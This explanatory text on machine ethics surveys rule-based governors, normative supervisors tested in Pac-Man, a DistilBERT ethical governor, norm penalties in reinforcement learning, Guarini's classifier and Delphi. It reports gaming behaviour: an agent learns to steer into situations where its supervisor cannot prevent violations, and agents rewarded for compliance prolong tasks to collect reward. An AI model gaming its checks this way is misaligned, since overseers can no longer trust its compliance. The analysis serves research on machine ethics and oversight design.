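A *governor* is a component that checks an agent's proposed action against rules and can block it. Suppose a language model runs the home-care assistant's conversations and proposes to text the daughter that her mother has refused a tablet. Rule 1 forbids this, so the governor blocks the message and the model has to propose something else. The main advantage of this arrangement is that the designer can later replace the language model without changing the rules.

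A governor still needs accurate information about whether the patient is competent and whether a particular text would reveal the refusal. If this information comes from the language model that the governor is checking, the same mistake can cause the model to produce a bad proposal and the governor to approve it.

Blocking forbidden actions also doesn't ensure that the agent takes required ones. Suppose serious harm is likely and the model's output is to offer the tablet again in an hour. No rule forbids offering a tablet, so a governor that only checks for forbidden actions allows it, and nobody alerts the nurse. To enforce Rule 2, the governor has to block every action except alerting the nurse.

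Ronald Arkin described an early governor in 2007, in a design for lethal military robots. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, its rules came from the international laws of war and the US Army's rules of engagement. The design had four main parts:

- An *ethical governor* suppressed lethal action.
- An *ethical behaviour control* kept the robot's behaviour within the rules.
- An *ethical adaptor* could update the constraints, but only to make them more restrictive.
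- A *responsibility advisor* handled the interaction with human operators.

The one-way adaptor suits a weapon well. If the robot learns the wrong lesson from experience, it may become too passive, but it can't permit itself to kill more people. The adaptor would suit the home-care assistant less well, because it could make the assistant steadily more reluctant to send messages until it stopped alerting the nurse.

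Arkin evaluated his approach on example scenarios. Shim and colleagues later built on it in a system that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The system's rules include a prohibition on yelling and an obligation to keep the patient safe. Sensors detect the verbal and non-verbal cues that trigger these rules.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) built a governor for reinforcement-learning agents, which they call a normative supervisor, and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After he eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade eating ghosts, so the agent had to give up those points to obey.

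At each move, the system works as follows:

1. **Facts.** The agent reports where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are possible.
2. **Translation.** The supervisor turns this report into logical statements and adds rules about what each move amounts to. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, for example, moving north counts as eating it.
3. **Reasoning.** A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid. It uses a logic of obligations and permissions in which rules can have exceptions.
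4. **Choice.** The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest expected score.

The translation step closes the gap that Jahn and colleagues point out between types of action and primitive operations. This translation is easy in a maze, where a few coordinates determine what counts as eating a ghost, but deciding what counts as revealing a refusal is much harder.

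When the rules forbid every possible move, the supervisor chooses the least bad one. For each move, it assumes that the agent must make that move, counts how many rules apply and how many are defeated, and subtracts the second number from the first. It then picks the move with the highest result. The calculation gives every rule the same weight, so the supervisor could choose one grave violation over two trivial ones unless the designer adds a safeguard.

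The learning part was a simple weighted sum of features of the maze, so this was not a neural hybrid. But the supervisor needs only facts and a list of moves, and a neural network could fill the same role. The results below come from an agent that had learned to eat scared ghosts, over 1,000 games for each set of rules:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
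| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic rule removed about 97.5% of the ghost-eating and hardly changed how often the agent won. The theorem prover took about a thousandth of a second per decision. In nearly all the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor with scared ghosts closing in, and every move, including standing still, risked eating one. The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can't stop the agent from getting into that position.

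The last two rows show what happens when the rules are too strict. With the areas around the power pellets off limits, Pac-Man can't reach all the food, so it can't win. If only the pellets are off limits, it can win but rarely does, partly because the agent learned to play without these rules. It keeps preferring a path that the supervisor blocks, and its second choice may be to stand still until a ghost arrives.

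In another experiment, Neufeld and colleagues created a loophole by adding a permission for Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it had eaten one. The agent broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They attribute the increase to learning. Each violation now led to more points, so the agent ended up more often in positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. A governor can therefore control each action and still let the agent learn to seek out situations where it can't follow the rules.

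The supervisor also depends on the facts staying true while a move is carried out. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man and the ghost could enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The supervisor's reasoning was correct when it approved the move, because the ghost wasn't scared yet, but the pellet scared the ghost immediately afterwards and Pac-Man ate it.

Because the parts are separate, they can be replaced. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor that uses a different rule reasoner, again in Pac-Man.

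### A governor for a robot arm

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes an ethical governor that itself contains a neural network. The governor reads a written description of a task, estimates the task's risk, and either lets a robot arm carry it out or moves the arm to a safe position.

The network is DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of actions labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. They kept 20% of the examples for validation. The risk score combines three numbers:

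*R* = 0.6 *p* + 0.2 *U* + 0.2 *V*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is unsafe, *U* is one minus the probability of the more likely label, and *V* is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm moves to its safe position if *R* reaches a threshold.

The formula does little to make the governor more careful when the network's confidence is low, because *U* is largest then but *V* is largest when confidence is high. With two labels, *R* also always rises when *p* rises, so a threshold on *R* has the same effect as some threshold on *p* alone. For example, *p* = 0.5 gives *R* = 0.4, so stopping the arm at a score of 0.4 is the same as stopping it at a probability of 0.5.

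The classifier was about 73% accurate. It missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones, or about 22%. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should miss fewer unacceptable cases than this, even if it raises more false alarms.

They also report that the network generalised poorly. *Loss* measures how far a network's predictions are from the right answers. During training, the loss fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the validation examples. The network was memorising its training examples and becoming confidently wrong about new ones. They recommend stronger safeguards against memorisation, more varied data or added symbolic constraints.

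The paper that makes that last suggestion has "neuro-symbolic" in its title, but its method has no rule base. The only explicit rule compares a score with a threshold, so someone who disagrees with a decision has no stated reason to dispute. The tests also used simulated task descriptions, and a description such as "Move the knife to the tray" reads the same whether or not a child is standing beside the tray. The researchers plan to add cameras and proximity sensing.

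### Reconciling two verdicts

A designer can also have the network and the rules produce separate verdicts and then combine them, as DelphiHYBRID does with a language model's judgments and written moral principles. This can help because one part may be right where the other is wrong. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1%.

The network and the rules rarely make independent errors. If the home-care network underestimates the harm from a missed dose, it will recommend protecting privacy, and rules that rely on the same estimate will too, so their agreement adds no evidence. For the rules to provide a useful second check, the designer needs to give them a separate source of facts, such as the medical record.

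### Turning rules into training penalties

Rules can also influence a network during training. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, write each norm as a precise description of what would violate it and attach a penalty. A small program tracks whether a violation has occurred and subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward. The network also receives the program's current state as input, so it can learn norms with deadlines. The method punishes violations because earlier work found that agents rewarded for compliance may prolong a task to collect more reward.

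The researchers tested this on a smaller Pac-Man maze with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. After training with a norm against eating ghosts, they ate 0.009 per game with DQN and 0.005 with PPO. Both rates are lower than the supervisor's 0.02 to 0.04, even though the supervisor worked in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid. This is probably because a trained agent can learn to stay out of traps, while the supervisor acts only after the agent is in one.

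However, the trained network alone selects each move, and the written norm doesn't determine how well it complies. In one test, a norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, while a lower-priority norm forbade eating ghosts. Given these same norms, PPO agents broke the higher-priority one in under 4% of games and DQN agents in over 40%.

Penalties also bring back the problem of putting moral considerations on a common scale. Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms to search for suitable penalties. They deliberately let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight worsening on a major one. Under a strict ranking, they argue, a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. This is a good argument against absolute priorities, but allowing such trade-offs means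 that a reader can no longer tell from the ranking what the agent will do.

Changing a norm requires more training, and false facts cause problems earlier than they would in a governor. If the system misses a violation during training, the agent receives no penalty and may learn that the conduct is acceptable. Developers who train language models on written rules face similar difficulties.

A designer can combine training with a governor. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), an agent learns its task and its norms together, and in some tests the supervisor keeps running to check the agent's actions. This is a sensible response to the problem of the agent that stood still in front of a blocked path, because an agent that has learned the rules should propose fewer forbidden moves.

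### What earlier designers built

Few of these connections had been seriously tested by 2020. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify a little under a quarter of the machines in their survey as hybrids of top-down and bottom-up design. Their main table lists 13 hybrids, although their appendix describes one as top-down. Six of the 13 had been tested against the judgments of experts or ordinary people, or against laws. Four had only example scenarios or results that looked reasonable, and three had no evaluation.

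The learned part was usually not a neural network. One system used a decision tree trained on ethicists' judgments about medical cases. Another used inductive logic to find general principles from solved dilemmas. Only two of the hybrids used neural networks, and one was Guarini's. In the survey's technical classification, no machine combines a neural network with logical rules. Wallach and Allen's case for hybrids was therefore well known for years before anyone had much evidence about the kind described here.

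Tolmeijer and colleagues also complain that the field had no benchmarks for checking whether a system worked. Pac-Man has since become a common test for reinforcement-learning agents that follow norms. Using the same game makes results easier to compare, but Pac-Man leaves out the hardest part of the home-care example because the program always receives correct information about whether a ghost is scared. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik published a systematic review of reinforcement learning in machine ethics in 2024.

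### The case for rules alone

The best reason to leave out the network is that people can then verify the whole system. Designers can use a *model checker*, a program that examines every state a system can reach and reports any that breaks a specification. They can also prove that the system behaves correctly if certain premises hold. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe ETHAN, a system that handles conflicts between air navigation rules. It ranks four principles, which protect people, animals, the aircraft and property in that order, and chooses the plan that violates them least. Its designers evaluated it with a model checker. Nobody can check a network's classification of "serious harm" in the same way, because there is no complete specification of serious harm.

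Rules alone can also handle more than one might expect. The survey describes Ethel, an eldercare system that oversees a patient's medicines, much like the assistant in the refused-dose example. A human overseer tells the system when the patient should take each medicine, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours the harm would take to peak, so the system needs no network to estimate harm. A designer could remove the other two uncertainties by giving the patient a "refuse" button and asking the nurse to record the patient's competence every morning.

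When a device handles a few medicines and a nurse visits regularly, this may well be the better product. It becomes inadequate when the facts change faster than people can enter them, for example when a patient who was lucid in the morning is confused by evening. It also takes a lot of human work. About three-quarters of the machines in the survey needed someone to prepare their input by hand.

A proof assumes that the specification is correct and widely accepted, and it does not show that the facts given to the rules are true. A hybrid can keep part of the benefit of proof, because a designer can still prove what its rule base will do with any given set of facts.

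### The case for learning alone

The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean would leave out explicit rules. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, their model combines virtue ethics, which judges an agent's character, with particularism, the view Dancy defends. It uses neural networks that improve through simulated evolution. They want the agent to learn good patterns of conduct, as a person might through experience.

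The case for using a network without a separate governor is strongest where the significance of a fact depends on other facts. A patient's request for privacy is normally a reason not to tell the nurse, but if the patient wants privacy in order to hide an overdose, the same request is a reason to tell her. A written rule has to fix in advance which way the request counts, whereas a network can learn how the facts interact. The network can also use details that no rule mentions, and no governor blocks the action it has learned to choose.

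The evidence for this approach is thin. The survey mentions a test run of Howard and Muntean's model but lists no evaluation of it. The approach also aims at virtue, which observers can't establish from an agent's actions alone. As Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, they need to know the reasons behind the actions. One home-care network might alert the nurse because the patient is in danger, and another because the conversation contains the name of a heart medicine. Both would look equally caring until a patient mentioned the medicine while talking about someone else and the second network alerted the nurse needlessly.

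## Training a network to classify moral cases

Howard and Muntean would leave the whole decision to a network, while most hybrids use one for a narrower task, such as estimating whether a missed dose will do serious harm. Either way, the network needs training, and the designer decides how to describe a case to it, whose judgments to use as the right answers, what it should output, and how high a probability must be before the agent acts on it. These decisions affect the agent's conduct as much as the written rules do, but few people see them.

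### Describing a case in phrases

A network takes numbers as input, so the designer first has to turn each case into numbers. One simple way is to choose a small, fixed vocabulary and give each phrase its own list of numbers, called a vector. Guarini did this for his Moral Case Classifier, a successor to the network he trained on 22 cases. Its vocabulary covers two people (Jack and Jill), two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences.

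The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that hold intermediate results, and one output unit. After each phrase, the program copies the hidden units' values to 24 context units, which feed them back in with the next phrase. This works as a short-term memory, so when "in self-defence" arrives, the network still has information about who killed whom. The target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

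Guarini tried two training methods. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also gets targets while the case is incomplete. For example, a killing might be labeled permissible after the network receives the motive, then impermissible after it receives the consequence. Subcase training was always faster and succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train. This suggests that judgments about incomplete cases are worth collecting. Nurses could judge a refusal of heart medicine on its own, then judge it again after learning that it is the third refusal in a row.

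The later experiments used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Some follow a thought experiment from a 1971 article on abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini's training set included four cases of killing someone to escape such a burden, labelled impermissible, and four of allowing someone to die for the same reason, labelled permissible. The test set had 33 cases of each kind, and the network classified all the cases of killing as impermissible and all the cases of allowing someone to die as permissible.

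The network made this distinction perfectly, but the test cases used the same few phrases as the training cases. Whoever codes a case with these phrases also makes much of the moral judgment in advance. To write "in self-defence", for example, they must already have established that Jack was in danger and that he acted for that reason. A home-care assistant has to work out such things from a conversation.

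### Does a network need principles?

Guarini built the classifier to study a philosophical dispute that matters to anyone writing moral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. Aristotle is an early source of the particularist view, since he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) explains that the dispute is about how moral reasoning works, so two people can take opposite sides and still agree about which actions are wrong.

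Jonathan Dancy defends an especially radical particularism, in which a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses someone who kills an attacker to save their own life. A defender of principles can replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A particularist replies that the features of this particular killing, not the amended principle, determine whether it was wrong.

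Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that neural networks might show how. A network's program contains mathematical rules for training, but nobody has to put a moral rule into it. Churchland (2015), in *Rules*, adds the example of his relative Aunt Betty. A stroke left her unable to form or understand any sentence, including any rule, yet she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He also argues that a basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not recall and apply the right one quickly enough to play.

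These examples are good evidence that people can behave well without consulting rules, but someone might still be able to write down the pattern in their behavior. A child can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar, yet linguists can describe the rules.

Guarini looked for such a pattern inside his network. The values of the 24 hidden units locate each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, where the network tends to place similar cases close together. To measure how far a case lies from a group of cases, he used the Mahalanobis distance:

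*D(x)* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the case, *μ* is the group's average, and *Σ* is its covariance matrix, which records how much the values vary and how they vary together. The measure accounts for the group's shape, so a case counts as closer if it lies in a direction in which the group is widely spread.

The network's output classified a case of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but its hidden-unit values placed the case closer to the permissible ones. Guarini explains this odd result with *contributory standards*, under which a fact always pushes the verdict in the same direction, though with varying force. Killing pushes towards impermissible, and escaping a burden pushes towards permissible. The escape outweighs the killing at the hidden units, but the killing outweighs it at the output.

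Two tests support this explanation. The network classified bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had never trained it directly on them. He then replaced the verb with a vector that the network had never received, giving "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified the case as permissible. If the network had treated killing to escape a burden as a single unit, it would be hard to explain why the killing and the freedom from burden have separate effects.

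Contributory standards leave some room for context. Planning can make a killing worse, as when a bank robber plans how to shoot the tellers. In a defensive war, planning may make killing less bad, because it keeps the killing within the laws of war. Planning has opposite effects in the two cases, as Dancy would expect, but killing counts against the action in both.

A weakness of the argument is that Guarini chose how the network should classify the cases. If he treated each fact as always counting for an act or always counting against it, a network that learned his labels would probably reproduce that pattern. His result shows that a network can contain something like principles even though nobody wrote them in, so networks are not automatically evidence for Dancy's view. It is much weaker evidence about whether human moral judgment has the same structure.

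In a hybrid system, the length of the moral principles may matter more than whether they exist. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He suspects that a principle filling one encyclopaedia volume would be too long. A computer could use a far longer one, and he estimates that the 200 million lines of code in the Debian 4.0 operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. A rule base of that size would still be explicit, but a nurse could not read through it and object to particular rules.

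### Changing a verdict

People often revise a moral verdict after comparing it with another case. Some readers changed their minds about abortion in pregnancies caused by rape when they saw how similar it was to the violinist case. In earlier work, Guarini considered using *contrast cases*, pairs of cases that differ in one respect, to test and revise a network's classifications. Suppose the home-care network rates a missed heart tablet as dangerous for a man and harmless for a woman whose records are otherwise the same. Unless a medical reason explains the difference, one of the ratings has to change.

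The Moral Case Classifier can't make this comparison because it classifies cases but does not examine its own answers. Guarini suggests passing its hidden values to a second process, which would try to state the standards implicit in the network and could send corrections back. This process might state them wrongly, so a mismatch between a stated standard and a verdict would show only that something needs checking. In the case of killing to escape a burden, the similarity between cases suggests a different verdict from the network's output, and the designer can't determine from either which verdict is morally right.

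Without such a process, an engineer has to change the labels and retrain the network. All the cases share its parameters, so correcting one verdict can change others that were right. Editing a written rule can also have unwanted effects, but a person can look up which cases mention the rule.

### Delphi

Delphi, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, takes ordinary English as input instead of a fixed vocabulary. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) as a network trained on descriptive judgments, which record what people think is right or wrong. They published a fuller account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Delphi's output for "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". The output changes to "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child,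 but is "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please a child.

Delphi started as UNICORN, a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B with extra training on common-sense questions. Many moral judgments depend on common sense, such as knowing what happens if a child touches an electric socket with a coin. The team then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments from four existing datasets. The largest, Social Chemistry, supplied about 1.5 million of them.

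The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate decisions people made. Software turned statements into questions, combined actions with different amounts of context, and negated some judgments to create statements that Delphi should reject. For example, it could change "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

The training results are somewhat encouraging for designers with fewer resources. Delphi was 86.9% accurate when trained on 0.1% of the examples (at most about 1,700) and 93.2% accurate when trained on all of them. Variety also helped. A training set that mixed bare actions such as "speaking" with detailed ones such as "speaking loudly in a library" gave 89.7% accuracy, while a set of bare actions seven times as large gave 87.1%. A hospital could plausibly collect a couple of thousand varied, carefully judged conversations,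 but it might not get the same accuracy from them.

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations to test how Delphi responds to added context. Its judgments always shifted in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift matched only 74.5% of the time. The direction may be enough for a verdict of "okay" or "wrong", but an agent that compares a probability with a threshold also needs the size to be right.

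### Comparing Delphi with general language models

The team reports that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on cases held back from training. Given no examples to learn from, GPT-3 scored 60.2%, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%.

The paper describes the 92.8% as agreement with crowdworkers' labels, but also says human annotators evaluated answers to 1,000 sampled cases. In its human evaluations, three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority view counted. This is a more lenient test than matching a label, because people may accept an answer they would not have given.

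Delphi also had the advantage of training on the collection that the test cases came from. When the researchers included examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, higher than GPT-4's accuracy without examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from the general models' lack of examples showing how these annotators judge borderline cases.

The comparison models, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), are also old, and much stronger models have replaced them, so the scores don't show whether a designer in 2026 still needs a specially trained classifier. To find out, the designer would have to give a current model the instructions and examples that the human labellers received and test it on cases from the device's setting.

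Newer studies of language models often measure something other than accuracy. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small, openly available model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people but one other person will die as a result. They varied either the switching mechanism or the identities of the people involved. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions and not intervening in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It also stated lower confidence for several versions that varied people's identities. The researchers kept only one response to each version, so chance could explain some of the variation. Such a small model is also a poor guide to what the strongest ones can do.

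Dasdan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models match common-sense morality in clear cases and diverge from it in ambiguous ones. If that is still true of current models, a general model would probably handle the refused vitamin tablet well, so the designer should spend most of the testing effort on cases that nurses find difficult.

### Who decides the right answers

The people who judged Delphi's training cases were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues took the judgments from existing datasets and had no direct access to the annotators, so they could only repeat whatever demographic information the original papers reported.

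The researchers behind Delphi defend learning from the public partly because it reduces the role of their own values. Their method resembles the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for patterns. But choosing whom to ask is also a moral choice. Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India and Sri Lanka as "normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. More data from the same annotators probably would not correct this.

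The team tested Delphi for bias with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They combined 38 rights with 213 identities to get 8,094 statements and counted each one Delphi disagreed with as a failure. The failure rate was 1.3% overall, about 6% for identities based on wealth or social class, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for those based on gender and sexual orientation.

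The wording of the statements may have caused some failures. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of the world as well as a moral claim. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. Labels for a home-care assistant could be ambiguous in the same way. If a designer asks nurses whether a refusal "is private", some may report what their hospital does and others what they think it should do.

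To reduce the bias, the researchers selected 78,131 queries people had typed into Delphi's public demonstration, many of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three annotators checked the answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. After training on these corrections as well, the new version, Delphi+, failed on 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of those with "should". Targeted data can roughly halve a known bias. But the researchers had to know which topics to look at, and choosing them brought back some of the personal judgment their method was meant to reduce.

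Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the project itself in *A word on machine ethics*, a rebuttal to the 2021 version of Delphi. Jiang and colleagues cite the same group for the objection that morality is individual and personal, so any systematic attempt to give machines human values is futile. Jiang and colleagues reply that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so a machine may be able to learn what most people share. They accept that societies differ and that norms change, and they want continuing input from people of many cultures. They also say that Delphi is not ready to act as an authority on everyday ethical decisions.

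This reply works best for broad norms, such as the prohibition of murder. Agreement on these norms is little help when families disagree about whether a daughter should know about her mother's refusals. A majority vote among annotators produces a label for such a case, but it doesn't give the minority a reason to accept it.

Designers of a hybrid system can avoid part of this problem by asking labellers narrower questions. Labellers mainly need clinical experience to judge whether the patient was confused tonight. The explicit rules then determine whether her privacy should give way, and the family can see and dispute that answer. Labelling a fall as "serious harm" still requires a nurse to judge both what happened and how much it matters.

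### What the network outputs

Narrower questions also change what the network produces. The main options for the refused dose are:

| Output | Example | What the rules can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A verdict | "Alerting the nurse is right" | Accept the verdict or override it |
| A graded verdict | Alerting the nurse is good, optional or bad | Separate optional actions from good ones |
| The probability of a fact | Serious harm: 0.30 | Apply a threshold, then find the rules that apply |

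Guarini's classifier produces verdicts. Delphi can sort actions into good, discretionary and bad, or answer in words, such as "it is irresponsible". For one of their accuracy scores, Jiang and colleagues merged the good and discretionary classes because the boundary between them is often unclear. Merging them may be reasonable for everyday manners, but a hybrid must distinguish an alert that Rule 2 requires from one that is merely allowed.

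In a hybrid with written rules, it is usually best for the network to output probabilities of facts rather than a verdict. A verdict already includes someone's view of how much privacy matters, so the rules would either repeat that judgment or contradict it. A verdict can also be right for the wrong reasons, and it gives the nurse no estimate to correct.

### Setting the threshold

A probability doesn't tell the agent what to do. Suppose the network gives serious harm a probability of 0.30. The assistant can make two mistakes. It can miss a real harm, which costs 10 on some scale, or it can alert the nurse needlessly, which costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

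- **Staying silent:** 0.30 × 10 = 3.0
- **Alerting the nurse:** 0.70 × 1 = 0.7

The assistant should alert the nurse, even though serious harm is less likely than not. In general, let *p* be the probability of harm, *M* the cost of missing it and *N* the cost of a needless alert. Alerting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, so the break-even threshold is:

*θ* = *N* / (*M* + *N*)

With these costs, *θ* = 1/11, or about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5, the same refusal would stay private, and the expected cost would be more than four times as high.

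A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad, though a designer may choose it because it looks neutral. A threshold of 0.7 would be right if a needless alert were more than twice as bad as a missed serious harm (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3), which few people would accept as a written rule.

This calculation uses payoffs, so a hybrid still has to put privacy and health on a common scale. Giving Rule 2 priority over Rule 1 doesn't determine the ratio of 10 to 1. But only that ratio matters here, and the designer can publish it with the rules.

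Penalties for errors also let the assistant account for the size of a harm. If the penalty for missing a harm is only 2, the threshold rises to 1/3 and a probability of 0.30 no longer justifies an alert. If the penalty is 100, the threshold falls to about 0.01. However, the designers must justify another number for each kind of harm.

A low threshold doesn't fit the wording of Rule 2, which requires the assistant to alert a nurse if serious harm is *likely*. With a threshold of 1/11, the log would record "serious harm was likely" as the reason for an alert when the network had put the probability at 0.30. The designer should replace "if serious harm is likely" with "if the risk of serious harm is at least one in eleven". A patient can then see how much risk it takes to override her privacy.

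The calculation also treats every needless alert as equally harmful. Just above the threshold, about ten alerts in eleven are needless. A nurse who gets many of these may stop reading alerts and miss a real emergency, so a needless alert can do more harm than a single interruption. The designer should check how many alerts a threshold would produce in a normal week before deciding how much harm to assign to each kind of error.

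### Calibration

The threshold only works as intended if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 0.30 happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is different from accuracy. A network that gives every answer with 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time is 80% accurate but very poorly calibrated.

To measure calibration, an engineer can group test cases by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the predicted outcome occurred. Suppose 200 refusals have an average predicted risk of 0.10, and serious harm follows in 5% of them. Another 100 have an average predicted risk of 0.30, and harm follows in 50%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, which give an average calibration error of 0.10 when weighted by the number of cases. The network's predictions are too high for the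 lower-risk group and too low for the higher-risk group.

If a network is consistently overconfident, a common remedy is *temperature scaling*. The engineer converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a number *T* greater than 1, and converts the result back. The engineer chooses the value of *T* that works best on a separate set of labelled cases. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.81, and a probability of 0.05 becomes about 0.19. This changes neither decision if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.09, the second case now triggers an alert. Overconfidence is therefore especially dangerous when the designer has set a low threshold.

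Calibration also depends on the labels. If the labels record what happened to patients, 0.30 can mean that 30% of such refusals lead to serious harm. If they record annotators' opinions, it means that about 30% of the annotators' answers would be "serious harm". Weighing the consequences of a decision requires the first kind of probability. Outcome records can supply it for harm, but no similar record shows whether a patient was competent to refuse, so estimates of competence will always depend on someone's judgment.

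A network that is well calibrated on hospital patients can still be badly wrong about people at home, who may be healthier or may have nobody to notice that they are ill. It can also be right on average while overstating the risk for one group and understating it for another, so engineers should check its calibration for each important group separately.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

The assistant doesn't have to choose between silence and an alert. It can ask someone to look at the case first. Suppose a review costs 0.5 on the same scale and the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Referring the case is best when a review costs less than either of the other options:

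- Below a probability of 0.05, silence is cheapest.
- Between 0.05 and 0.5, a review is cheapest.
- Above 0.5, an immediate alert is cheapest.

At 0.30, the review has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for an alert, so the assistant should refer the case. A review is never worthwhile if its expected loss is above about 0.9. Reviewers' mistakes and delays add to this loss. A review that arrives the next morning is no use if the harm happens overnight.

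The choice of reviewer also raises a moral problem, because by referring the refusal to the nurse, the assistant tells her what Rule 1 may require it to keep private. The reviewer could instead be an on-call pharmacist who receives the drug, the dose and the number of missed days, but not the patient's name. It may be better still to ask the patient, "Do you mean not now, or not today?", which takes almost no time and reveals nothing to anyone else.

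Disagreement among labellers is another useful signal, but majority labels discard it because votes of three to two and five to nothing produce the same label. For one set of difficult queries, Jiang and colleagues collected five judgments per query and reported the unanimous cases separately from the disputed ones. A designer could train a network to predict such disagreement and refer the cases where it predicts a divided vote.

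A referral rule based on probabilities will let a wrong answer through if the network gives it a probability of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of unusual query on which Delphi can make mistakes that people rarely make, and they later added written moral principles in DelphiHYBRID. The home-care assistant can look up the name of a drug without using the network, so a written rule can refer every refusal of a drug that was missing from the training data, however confident the network is.

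## Writing rules and selecting the one that applies

Once the agent has decided which facts to accept, it applies its rules to them to reach a decision. Ordinary if-then rules work badly when two of them conflict. Suppose the home-care assistant's privacy and alert rules are strict, with no priority between them. When a competent patient refuses her heart medicine for the third day, the alert rule requires the assistant to tell the nurse and the privacy rule forbids it. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could also conclude something unrelated, such as that it should unlock the front door.

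Adding "unless serious harm is likely" to the privacy rule would remove the contradiction, but exceptions like this build up into the ever-longer lists that Tolmeijer and colleagues describe. The program must also rule out every exception before it can apply the rule. If one exception covers patients who have agreed to share everything with their nurse, a program with no information on whether this patient has agreed can't classify her refusal as private.

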